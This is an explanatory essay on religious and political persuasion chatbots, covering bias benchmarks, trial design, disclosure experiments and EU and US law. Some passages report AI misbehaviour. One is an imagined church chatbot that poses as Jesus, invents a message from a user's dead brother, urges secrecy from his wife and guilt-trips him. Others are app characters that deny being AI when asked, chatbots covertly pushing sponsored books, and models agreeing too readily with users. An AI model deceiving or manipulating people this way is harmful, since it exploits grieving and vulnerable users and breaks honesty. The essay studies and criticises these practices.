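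It is reasonable to demand a safety study from the sponsor of a persuasive chatbot, because rare harms become common over millions of conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 does someone serious harm. A missionary who has 500 conversations a year would do such harm about once in twenty years, and nobody would demand a safety study from him or her. A chatbot that has 10 million would do it 1,000 times a year. This scale alone doesn't make persuasion wrong. Printed Bibles and party broadcasts have also reached millions, and if one honest conversation is acceptable, a million should be too.

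Scale also concentrates power, which is a greater worry in politics than in most religious markets. A user who distrusts one chatbot can try another if dozens of movements run them. But if a single party or company supplies the chatbot that most citizens use, its slant could change an election even if every conversation were polite and nobody felt pressured.

### The same question, answered in two ways

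Suppose Daniel's brother, who never believed in God, died last month. At one in the morning, Daniel asks an evangelical church's chatbot whether his brother is in hell.

In the acceptable version, the chatbot has already told him that it is an AI program, that the church runs it, and that the church hopes its users will become Christians. It says it is sorry about his brother. It explains what the church teaches about people who die without faith, shows him the passages that teaching is based on, and adds that other Christians read them differently. It asks whether he has anyone to talk to tonight and gives him a pastor's number without asking for his own. When he wonders whether he should be baptised, it describes what the church expects of its members and suggests that he take his time and discuss it with people who know him. When he says he is tired, it wishes him goodnight.

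In the unacceptable version, the chatbot speaks as Jesus. It tells Daniel that his brother is asking for him, and that he must pray now or they may never meet again. It advises him not to mention this to his wife, saying she would not understand. When he says he needs to sleep, it replies that his brother would be heartbroken to see him go. After he prays, it asks for his phone number and a donation.

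Both chatbots try to convert Daniel, talk about hell and respond to his grief, but they treat his judgement differently. The first tells him who is speaking and what its purpose is, gives reasons the church itself accepts, and leaves him free to check them with others and to stop. The second claims an authority it doesn't have, invents a message from a dead man, sets a false deadline, cuts him off from his wife and makes him feel guilty for leaving. Any one of these would be a serious fault, even without the request for money.

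The first version may still hurt him. If the church teaches that unbelievers go to hell, an honest chatbot can't promise Daniel that his brother is safe. A kind minister might put off that answer until morning, and the church could tell its chatbot to do the same. But if Daniel insists on knowing what the church believes, telling him is not manipulation, even if he or others hate the doctrine.

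## How can a chatbot's influence on belief be tested?

Researchers can test a chatbot's answers or its effect on the people who talk to it. Testing answers is quick and cheap because software can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. Testing the effect on people is slow and expensive, but it is the only way to find out whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

### Testing advice about conversion

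The 2026 study *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* is the most thorough test of how models respond to people considering a change of religion. It covers 14 positions: Catholicism, evangelical and mainline Protestantism, Sunni and Shia Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism, Sikhism, Judaism, the Bahá'í Faith, the Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Switching from any one of these to any of the other 13 gives 182 possible conversions. For each, a simulated user wrote that they had held the first position all their life, felt drawn to the second, and wanted the model's thoughts. Twenty models each answered all 182 messages, giving 3,640 answers.

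GPT 5.4 scored every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. To check these scores, six people rated 28 of the answers, four from each level of the scale. GPT 5.4 came within a point of the human consensus in 88 per cent of comparisons. This is reassuring, but the 28 answers were less than 1 per cent of the total. GPT 5.4 was also one of the models under test. It was told that the task was to detect bias, and the human raters also had this in mind, so both may have been primed to see it.

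For each religion, the study's main measures use J, the average score when users want to join it, and L, the average score when they want to leave it.

directional preference = J − L

asymmetry = the size of J − L, ignoring the sign, averaged over all religions

supportiveness = J + L − 8, averaged over all religions

Suppose a model's answers average 5.2 when users want to join Sikhism and 3.6 when they want to leave it, on a scale where 4 is neutral. The asymmetry is 5.2 − 3.6 = 1.6, and the model favours joining because the joining score is higher. Supportiveness is 5.2 + 3.6 − 8 = 0.8, so the model is mildly encouraging overall. This is twice the 0.4 by which the average score, 4.4, exceeds neutral, because the formula adds the two scores' differences from neutral instead of averaging them.

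A fourth measure, dispersion, starts by adding, for each religion, the distance of J from the model's average joining score to the distance of L from its average leaving score. Dispersion is the average of these sums over all religions. It can detect unequal treatment that asymmetry misses. For example, a model that encouraged people equally warmly to join and to leave Buddhism, but was less encouraging about joining or leaving any other religion, would have no asymmetry for Buddhism but would still treat it differently from the rest.

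A small positive directional preference means little by itself, because a model's preferences across the 14 religions must add up to zero. Every answer about moving from one religion to another counts once as leaving and once as joining. If a model's answers all scored 4, except for a 1 whenever someone wanted to become a Jehovah's Witness, each of the other 13 religions would show a preference of about +0.23, even though the model had not encouraged anyone to join them.

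The largest preferences are too consistent to explain away like this.

| Religion | Users who want to join | Users who want to leave | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Encouraged | Roughly neutral | All 20 favour it |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Discouraged | Encouraged | All 20 disfavour it |
| Bahá'í Faith | Encouraged | Less encouraged | No, Grok leans against it |
| Atheism and agnosticism | Encouraged | Encouraged even more | No, Grok 4.20 favours both |
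| Buddhism | About the same as leaving | About the same as joining | No, they split sharply |

A single ranking can mislead. According to Premier Christian News, agnosticism received positive responses 70 per cent of the time, more often than any other position, compared with 61 per cent for Catholicism and 3.1 per cent for Jehovah's Witnesses. It still ranks among the least preferred because the models responded even more positively to people leaving it. Buddhism looks neutral on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models disfavoured it.

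The religions involved accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores, the choice of model for 15 per cent, and combinations of model and religion for another 21 per cent. The researchers infer that developers' later training shapes these answers, because models that learned from similar text would otherwise give more similar answers. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of any kind, while the others tended to encourage them, perhaps because models often give users the answers they want. Grok 4.20 had by far the largest asymmetry. For every religion, more than a fifth of its answers were strongly encouraging or strongly discouraging.

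In a smaller test with three models and four religions, rewording the message, for example to say that the user had already decided, did not change the overall pattern. The study did not test longer conversations or languages other than English, and it did not measure whether real people followed the advice.

The paper avoids calling the asymmetries bias, but Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) and Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) both use the word in their headlines. The paper was right to be careful, as the case of the Jehovah's Witnesses shows. When a Protestant wanted to join them, GPT 5.4 warned about shunning and limited tolerance of dissent. A friend who knew about those practices might give the same warning, but a perfectly symmetrical model would have to leave it out or invent an equivalent for Methodists.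 It is much harder to think of a fact about Buddhism that would justify one model recommending it and another advising against it.

A sponsor could run the same test on its own belief-promoting chatbot. But a church's chatbot should show a large preference for the church's religion, so the score would not show whether it was behaving well. Testers would learn more by reading what it tells people who want to leave the church. An answer that explains the church's teaching and wishes them well could get the same score, 2 out of 7, as one that predicts disaster for their families.

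### Testing what models leave out

The study of conversion advice came from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), run by four religious universities: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Gerrit Gong, a senior Latter-day Saint leader, announced the consortium in October 2025. The B.H. Roberts Foundation helped fund the research, and its executive director, Josh Coates, is a co-author. In its presentation slides, CEFE-AI (2026) says it is "Not a proselytizing effort" and does not aim to embarrass AI companies. The universities have an interest in how AI treats religion, and the conversion study includes the faith of the university that led the work. But they have published their methods, so others can check them.

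The consortium also tested whether general-purpose assistants mention religion when people ask for personal advice. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions, such as how to recover from heartbreak or save a marriage after infidelity. None of the questions was meant to be about religion. An answer got full credit if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, even in passing. On average, only about 8 per cent of answers did.

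For comparison, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions by how far they would expect a religious reference in the answer. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives these results:

| Topic | People expected religion | AI mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The gap is real, but the way the researchers chose their questions makes it look larger than it is. They began with 343 questions, many of which software had selected because a good answer seemed likely to involve religion. After the survey, they kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. A test built this way will always produce a large gap, so the table can't show how often assistants neglect religion in ordinary use.

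The survey asked people to imagine questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people" and to say what they would expect to hear. Someone could expect a neighbour to mention God without wanting ChatGPT to do so. The average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "maybe".

Some of the paper's examples don't support its argument well. When asked "How old is the universe?", GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years and gave a short list of evidence. Wingate and colleagues point out that the answer left out creation narratives, but many religious people would be content with it. The paper treats another answer as having no religious content, though the model advised a remorseful user to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. That suggestion arguably should have earned credit.

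The paper is also inconsistent about which topics prompt models to mention religion least. According to its abstract, models mention religion more readily for abstract questions than for practical troubles such as grief. Its main results show the reverse, with grief among the highest-scoring topics and meaning and purpose among the lowest. The discrepancy may come from analysing two different sets of questions, but until someone resolves it, the claim that AI treats religion as philosophy and not as practical help is weakly supported.

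### Secular bias or proper restraint?

Those who see a secular bias argue that leaving religion out is a choice like any other, because an assistant that suggests a therapist but never a rabbi steers people towards one kind of help. Wingate told The Economist that faith will weaken if companies make secularism the default. The magazine's own analysis, in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026), found OpenAI's models more secular than survey respondents in any country. That is far from the stated aim of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, according to Fauria (2026) in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*.

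One argument for restraint is that an assistant usually doesn't know whom it is talking to. A grieving atheist may find a suggestion to pray insulting, and a Hindu may not want to be sent to a pastor. People who want religious advice can ask for it. *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026), from the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, adds that nobody has shown that including religion improves the advice, and questions whether AI should give ethical guidance at all.

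Another benchmark, *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate these arguments. It contains 555 personal dilemmas based on the texts of seven religious traditions and on secular philosophy. Kadous also developed the Islamic chatbot Ansari. Five models answered each dilemma, and then the simulated user pushed back. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise member of it would say). For Catholic and Sunni Muslim dilemmas, the average score after the pushback was −0.03 when users did not mention their faith. Adding a line saying that the user was a practising believer raised it to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71.

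So the models can mostly give advice suited to a believer, but they don't give it by default. This supports defenders of restraint, since users can get most of what they want by adding a sentence about themselves, but also critics, since users who don't think to add one get secular advice that looks neutral. Kadous and colleagues describe the default as the approach of a secular counsellor, who treats guilt as something to relieve and a vow as open to renegotiation. They consider this approach defensible in secular counselling but object when it is treated as neutral.

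One of their examples shows how hard it is to agree on a good answer. A practising Catholic makes medical decisions for a dying father, and the family favours an assisted death. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained why the Church rejects this, described palliative care and suggested calling a priest. A judge scored this answer +1. The user then asked the model to set faith aside and advise "as a proxy, not a parishioner". It did so, saying that the father's own choice would carry great weight, and its score fell to −1. By the standard of Catholic teaching, the model gave way under pressure, but a secular critic could say it did what the user asked.

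An assistant could reasonably take a middle course by asking whether the user would like a religious perspective, or by mentioning clergy alongside therapists, as Wingate and colleagues also suggest. More religious content doesn't guarantee fairer treatment. Grok 4.20 was one of the two best models at mentioning religion, according to Deseret News, and the worst on conversion asymmetry.

### Comparing AI with public deliberation

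None of these benchmarks measures whether anyone's beliefs change. Researchers who do measure this also need a way to judge whether the change was good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of organised public discussion.

Hewitt and colleagues use the deliberative poll as their standard, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about tax or energy can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. If AI conversations shift opinion on the same proposals in the same directions as the deliberative poll, that counts in the AI's favour.

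The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Roughly half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered voting, energy, taxes and benefits, but none concerned religion. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

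About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support after deliberation also tended to gain support after a conversation with AI, and the link was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the political ones (p = 0.02). The travel group showed no significant link, but it was only a third as large, so a weak link would have been harder to detect and the difference between the groups is less certain than it appears.

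The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others. They rated GPT-5, for example, less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models.

AI conversations did not bring people's views closer together as deliberation had. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened slightly with AI, though not clearly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models agree with users too readily. A chatbot also can't bring users face to face with a neighbour who would lose her job under the proposal.

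### Would that standard suit religion?

Deliberative polls seem a poor standard for judging religious change. Citizens have to settle on one tax policy, so it matters what they would jointly think after a fair discussion, but they don't have to settle on one religion. If a random sample of Americans met for a weekend and became slightly more Christian on average, a Muslim would have no reason to think the shift was in the right direction, especially since most of the participants would already have been Christian.

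Such a poll would also be hard to organise. Someone would have to write briefing materials that Catholics, Hindus and atheists all accepted as balanced, and decide who counts as an expert on whether God exists. Many believers would reject the premise that faith should follow from weighing arguments, because they think faith comes through grace, worship or belonging to a people. Webb Keane, an anthropologist whom Fauria interviewed, makes a related objection to AI companies' interest in religion. He argues that treating religion as a set of extractable principles favours the traditions that see themselves that way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is rooted in Western liberal democracy and warn developers against training models to match it.

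Testers could still use some features of deliberation, checking whether a user heard the main objections, learned accurate facts, and kept the new view after talking to people who disagreed. Someone who becomes a Baptist after doing these things has made an informed decision, whichever way a random sample of people might have moved. This test concerns how the person decided, so it would apply equally to someone who left the Baptists.

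### How to run a trial

Suppose an evangelical church wants to know how its chatbot affects the beliefs of adults outside the faith. Researchers would recruit people willing to discuss religion with an AI, tell them that the church sponsors it, and randomly assign them to one of three conversations. One group would discuss religious questions with the church's chatbot. Another would discuss travel with the same underlying model. A third would discuss the same religious questions with that model, but without the church's instructions or library.

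The third group matters because talking about God for half an hour may change people's views no matter who they talk to. Comparing the church's chatbot with the travel conversation measures the chatbot's total effect, and comparing it with the third group measures how much the church's design added.

Participants would state their beliefs before the conversation, right after it, a month later and a year later. The later surveys would also ask about prayer, attendance and membership, and with participants' permission a local church could confirm who had joined. Researchers should publish their planned outcomes in advance, so that they can't measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that changed. They should also count everyone they assigned to a group, including people who closed the chatbot after one message, because dropping those people would make the chatbot look more persuasive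 than it is.

Accuracy needs a separate check. Members of the church can judge whether the chatbot presents its doctrine correctly, but Muslim scholars should review what it says about Islam, and historians should review its claims about when the gospels were written. Reviewers should read whole conversations to catch statements that are true but misleading.

An average can hide harm to a few people, so the trial should look separately at participants who are bereaved, lonely or in poor mental health. The researchers would ask these participants whether they felt pressured, slept worse or withdrew from family or friends. An independent panel should be able to stop the trial. It would be wrong to expose recently bereaved people to a version the researchers already suspect of exploiting grief, so the most worrying designs may have to be tested only with simulated users.

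### How many people would it take?

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. A common rule of thumb gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

people per group = 16 × variance ÷ difference²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A shift in belief of d = 0.2 is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the formula gives 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 people per group. Many of the persuasion experiments were at least this large.

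Joining a church is much harder to study, because it is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the travel group would join within a year anyway, and the chatbot raises this to 1.5 per cent. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the average rate, here 0.0125. That gives 0.0125 × 0.9875 = 0.01234, and the difference is 0.005:

16 × 0.01234 ÷ 0.005² = about 7,900 people per group

| Aim | People needed per group |
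|---|---|
| Detect a shift in belief of d = 0.2 | 400 |
| Detect a shift of d = 0.1 | 1,600 |
| Detect d = 0.2 among the bereaved, if they are a tenth of participants | 4,000 |
| Detect a rise in joining from 1% to 1.5% | 7,900 |
| The same rise, if 30% of people drop out before the end | About 11,300 |

This largely explains why researchers have measured beliefs and not conversions. With three groups and 30 per cent dropping out, the trial would need to recruit nearly 34,000 people. A university would struggle to pay for that, but a sponsor with a popular chatbot might have that many visitors in a week. It could ask them for consent and randomly give them different versions, such as one that invites people to church and one that only answers questions. That would show which version brings more people to church and which leaves more people feeling pressured, though not what happens to people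 who use no chatbot.

Sponsors would have to repeat some of these tests whenever the underlying model changed. A CEFE-AI researcher told Deseret News that, in unpublished findings, new versions of models such as Claude and Grok at first show less knowledge of religious groups than the versions they replace. Repeating a 34,000-person trial for each update is not feasible, but rerunning the accuracy check and the 182 conversion messages would take very little time.

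### What AI developers test

The companies that make the underlying models publish safety frameworks listing dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model acquires them. They differ on whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked it alongside threats such as cyberattacks, but in April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and said its usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour would cover it instead. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's framework set no threshold for persuasion that year. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 versions may not describe their practice in late 2026.

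OpenAI says in the December 2025 version of its guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it" (quoted in CEFE-AI). Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the Model Spec or in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution. Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's research on "wisdom traditions", told The Economist that the company takes care not to align its model with any single tradition.

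These commitments cover little of what a belief-promoting chatbot does. Thresholds like Google DeepMind's concern severe, large-scale harm, so a chatbot that pressures a few hundred lonely people would never reach them. A developer also usually tests its own model, not the version that a church or party has given a creed, a library and a goal. A model that is even-handed in those tests may behave very differently once a sponsor has told it to win converts, and only someone with access to the finished chatbot can check whether it does.

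## What should users be told?

Users who ask a chatbot about God cannot run a trial of it first, so they depend on what its sponsor chooses to tell them. They could reasonably want to know whether they are talking to an AI, who sponsors it, what the sponsor has told it to promote, and what will happen to their messages and any contact details they give.

A sponsor can be open about one of these and silent about the others. Visitors to the website of the Redeemed Christian Church of God could see who ran Apostle Stephen, but the chatbot described a phone number as "essential" when it wasn't. ChristianGPT's maker publishes its evangelistic aims on a transparency page, but few users are likely to look it up before they start typing.

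### Characters that deny being bots

The makers of Text With Jesus tell users that the app uses AI, but The Japan Times reported in 2025 that its Moses and Jesus characters did not acknowledge this when a user asked. The app then ran on GPT-5. Its founder, Stéphane Peter, said this model stayed in character better than earlier ones and could deny more forcefully that it was a bot.

A chatbot playing Jesus could answer honestly when a user asks whether he is a bot, and stay in role for everything else. Peter could fairly object that users chose an app labelled as AI, and that a character who keeps interrupting the story makes a poor teacher. But a user who asks this question has already interrupted the story, and this is when she most needs the truth. She may be a child on a parent's phone, or someone who read the front page months ago and has begun to wonder. As models get better at following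 instructions, a denial also becomes harder to excuse as a glitch.

### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

In most experiments, telling people they are talking to an AI makes little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. What participants were told they were talking to made no significant difference.

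The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45 per cent clearly took the speaker for a human and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. In Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin cautions that who seems to be speaking may still matter in other settings.

Whether people thought they were talking to an AI did matter in a later study of Covid-19 conspiracy theories. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) told some people that they were debating an AI and others that they were debating a human, such as a journalist. Belief fell by 7 points in the AI group and by about 13 in the human group. People also thought the supposed human was more neutral. The true gap could be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that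 they were talking to a human, and such people may be harder to persuade in general. Still, a sponsor might make its chatbot more persuasive by passing it off as a person.

An AI label can have little effect on a chatbot's persuasiveness when users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. It moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. Even in the unlabelled group, at least 98 per cent knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent wrongly remembered seeing a label.

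Religion may be different, because believers care whether a preacher shares their faith. The online sermon study by Jackson and colleagues suggests this, but its participants read a sermon rather than talking with an AI.

### Does it help to reveal the aim?

Before the conversation, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group a card with the AI label and the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions. A banner repeated the warning throughout the conversation. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but it moved this group by only 6.3 points, about half as much as it moved the others. People who saw the card wrote slightly more messages and reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads.

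The card also revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, which would make many people suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of revealing those orders from the effect of revealing the aim. An honest notice from a church that never gave such orders would not mention any, so it might reduce persuasion less.

A much vaguer warning had a similar effect in the United States. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people. Some read a few lines explaining that people can prompt an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on people's opinions by 48 per cent without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, also telling people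 which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Much of the benefit may come from remembering that a chatbot can be used to push an agenda.

Warnings can also make people resist good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told ChatGPT to stay truthful while correcting beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction's effect by up to 28 per cent. People given the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more. A notice on a church's chatbot might make a Muslim reader doubt an accurate date for a gospel as well as a weak argument for the Trinity.

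In two other settings, warnings did not clearly help. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) asked people to write short essays with an assistant that suggested slanted phrases. In one experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The researchers warned some of them about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who were never told. Most users thought the suggestions were balanced.

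The other setting was shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22 per cent chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot told to push those titles, 61 per cent did. When the researchers added a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot, the figure was 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

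Warnings worked in some studies and not in others, perhaps because some kinds of influence are easier to resist once people know about them. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to change her view on housing can think of objections. It is harder to argue with a phrase that has ended up in her own essay, and a shopper may have no reason to resist a book that looks enjoyable. No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, a warning would help more when a chatbot argues for the resurrection than when it helps someone write a prayer.

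None of these experiments involved religious persuasion or isolated the effect of naming a sponsor. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, all participants knew that a campaign was behind the conversation.

### Reasons to tell them anyway

Telling users everything would be worthwhile even if a church's chatbot converted just as many of them, because people have a right to decide whom they talk to. Mrs Kyriakaki, the Greek woman whose visitors turned out to be Jehovah's Witnesses, said she would not have let them in if she had known. Outside a study, some people would close the app after reading the notice, but the experiments can't measure this benefit well because their participants had agreed to talk and had to complete a minimum number of exchanges.

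A notice also makes it easier to hold a sponsor responsible. Users know whom to complain to, and journalists can compare the stated aim with what the chatbot does. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on 7-point scales. The AI label alone had no such effect.

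If a notice naming its sponsor halves a chatbot's persuasive effect, a ministry that adds one will be at a disadvantage to a rival that doesn't, which is a reason to require the same notice from everyone. But a uniform rule could endanger a user in Iran, where a banner naming a Christian ministry could expose her to anyone who glances at her phone. She still needs to know who is behind the chatbot, perhaps more than anyone, but the ministry should tell her once and leave no trace on the screen.

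### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty, as the law firm Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The only delay to the transparency rules was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add them, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

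The duty can apply to missions based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as any organisation, wherever it is based, that develops an AI system or has one developed and offers it in the EU under its own name. A Texas ministry that commissions a chatbot for French users would be a provider. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a parish that puts its name on another ministry's ready-made chatbot, because according to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the duty does not apply to organisations that merely deploy a system.

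Providers need not tell users that they are talking to an AI if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, as the law firm Covington points out. Since nearly everyone in the British experiment recognised the AI without a label, many sponsors could try to rely on this exemption. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* describes draft guidelines under which, when a notice is necessary, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". A clear notice on the front page, like that of Text With Jesus, is better. Regulators would have to decide whether it still counts as informing users when the characters then deny being AI, but the denial plainly works against the purpose of the law.

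California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, is narrower. Section 17941 of the state's Business and Professions Code bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that poses as a human missionary and urges someone to be baptised, though it could cover one that poses as a human to sell a subscription or seek votes. A bill to amend the law, Assembly Bill No. 410 (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

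California and New York also passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's Senate Bill 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. As enacted, it requires a clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. New York's law requires a notice at the start and reminders every three hours for all users. An AI Jesus that remembers a user's troubles may well count as a companion, while a tool for looking up church documents probably doesn't. But California's general notice requirement might not apply even to the AI Jesus, since few reasonable people would mistake it for a human.

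The EU's rules on political advertising require more disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest these rules as a model for persuasive chatbots, although the rules were not written for them.

| Law | It is an AI | Who sponsors it | What it promotes | What happens to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| California's bot law | Only for deceptive selling or vote-seeking | No | No | No |
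| California and New York companion laws | Yes, in the cases above | No | No | No |
| EU political advertising rules | No | Yes | Partly: advertisers must label political ads | Partly: how they used data for targeting |

Privacy laws fill some of the last column. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to tell people why they collect personal data and who receives it, and gives extra protection to data about religious or political beliefs. None of the chatbot laws in the table would require a church to reveal that it had told its chatbot to win converts.

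### A model notice

An imaginary Hillside Church could cover all four points in a few lines, which users would see before they typed anything:

> This is an AI program, not a person, and it will tell you so whenever you ask. Hillside Church runs it and hopes you will become a Christian. The program will argue for Christianity, and it can make mistakes. The church keeps your messages for 30 days, and two staff members can read them. The company that supplies the AI also receives them. You don't have to give your name or phone number. If you do, someone from the church will contact you.

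This leaves out the chatbot's full instructions and the list of texts it answers from, which the church could put behind a link. If software rates how promising each visitor is so that staff can follow up with the keenest, the church should tell users that too. It should also explain what it expects of members, such as regular giving, but this would be more useful when a user asks about joining.

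Regular users may stop paying attention to the notice, which is one reason the chatbot must also answer honestly when someone asks what it is. The notice is also useful only if what the church says in it is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit, because a user cannot check whether the church really deletes her messages after 30 days.

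## Who can govern belief-promoting AI, and by what means?

A user cannot check whether Hillside Church deletes her messages, so someone with power over the church has to check. A regulator can fine a sponsor, but it must first prove a breach and then find assets it can legally seize. A government that controls religion can block a chatbot. The company that supplies the underlying model can cut off a sponsor anywhere in the world, unless the sponsor runs its own copy of an open model. A religious body can declare that a chatbot does not represent the faith, which no secular court can do, but the declaration will matter only to people who respect that body.

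### Europe's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans that might cover a missionary chatbot, one on manipulative techniques and one on exploiting vulnerable people. Both have applied since February 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Neither ban mentions religious or political persuasion, so they apply whatever the sponsor is promoting.

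The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban on manipulation into four conditions. An authority must show all four, and a plausible causal link between the technique, the person's behaviour and the harm. We can apply this test to the second of Daniel's two chatbots, assuming that he lives in Dublin. It spoke as Jesus, invented a message from his dead brother and asked for a donation once he had prayed.

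| Condition | What it means | Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplied or used an AI system | Covers the maker and the organisation that deploys it | Met |
| The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Signals below awareness, tactics that undermine free choice, or false information that deceives | Probably met by the invented message |
| The technique materially distorted his behaviour | He was much less able to make an informed decision, and decided something he otherwise would not have | Plausibly met if he gave money because of the message |
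| Significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely | Serious physical, psychological or financial damage | Not met by a €50 gift, but perhaps by lost savings or a breakdown |

The harms the Commission describes under the last condition do not include changing religion. This is good for religious freedom, but it also means that a chatbot could deceive thousands of converts without breaking the ban, as long as serious harm was unlikely. Consumer law does not require serious harm, so it might still apply to a company that lied to sell minutes with an AI Jesus. It would be harder to use against a church whose chatbot is free.

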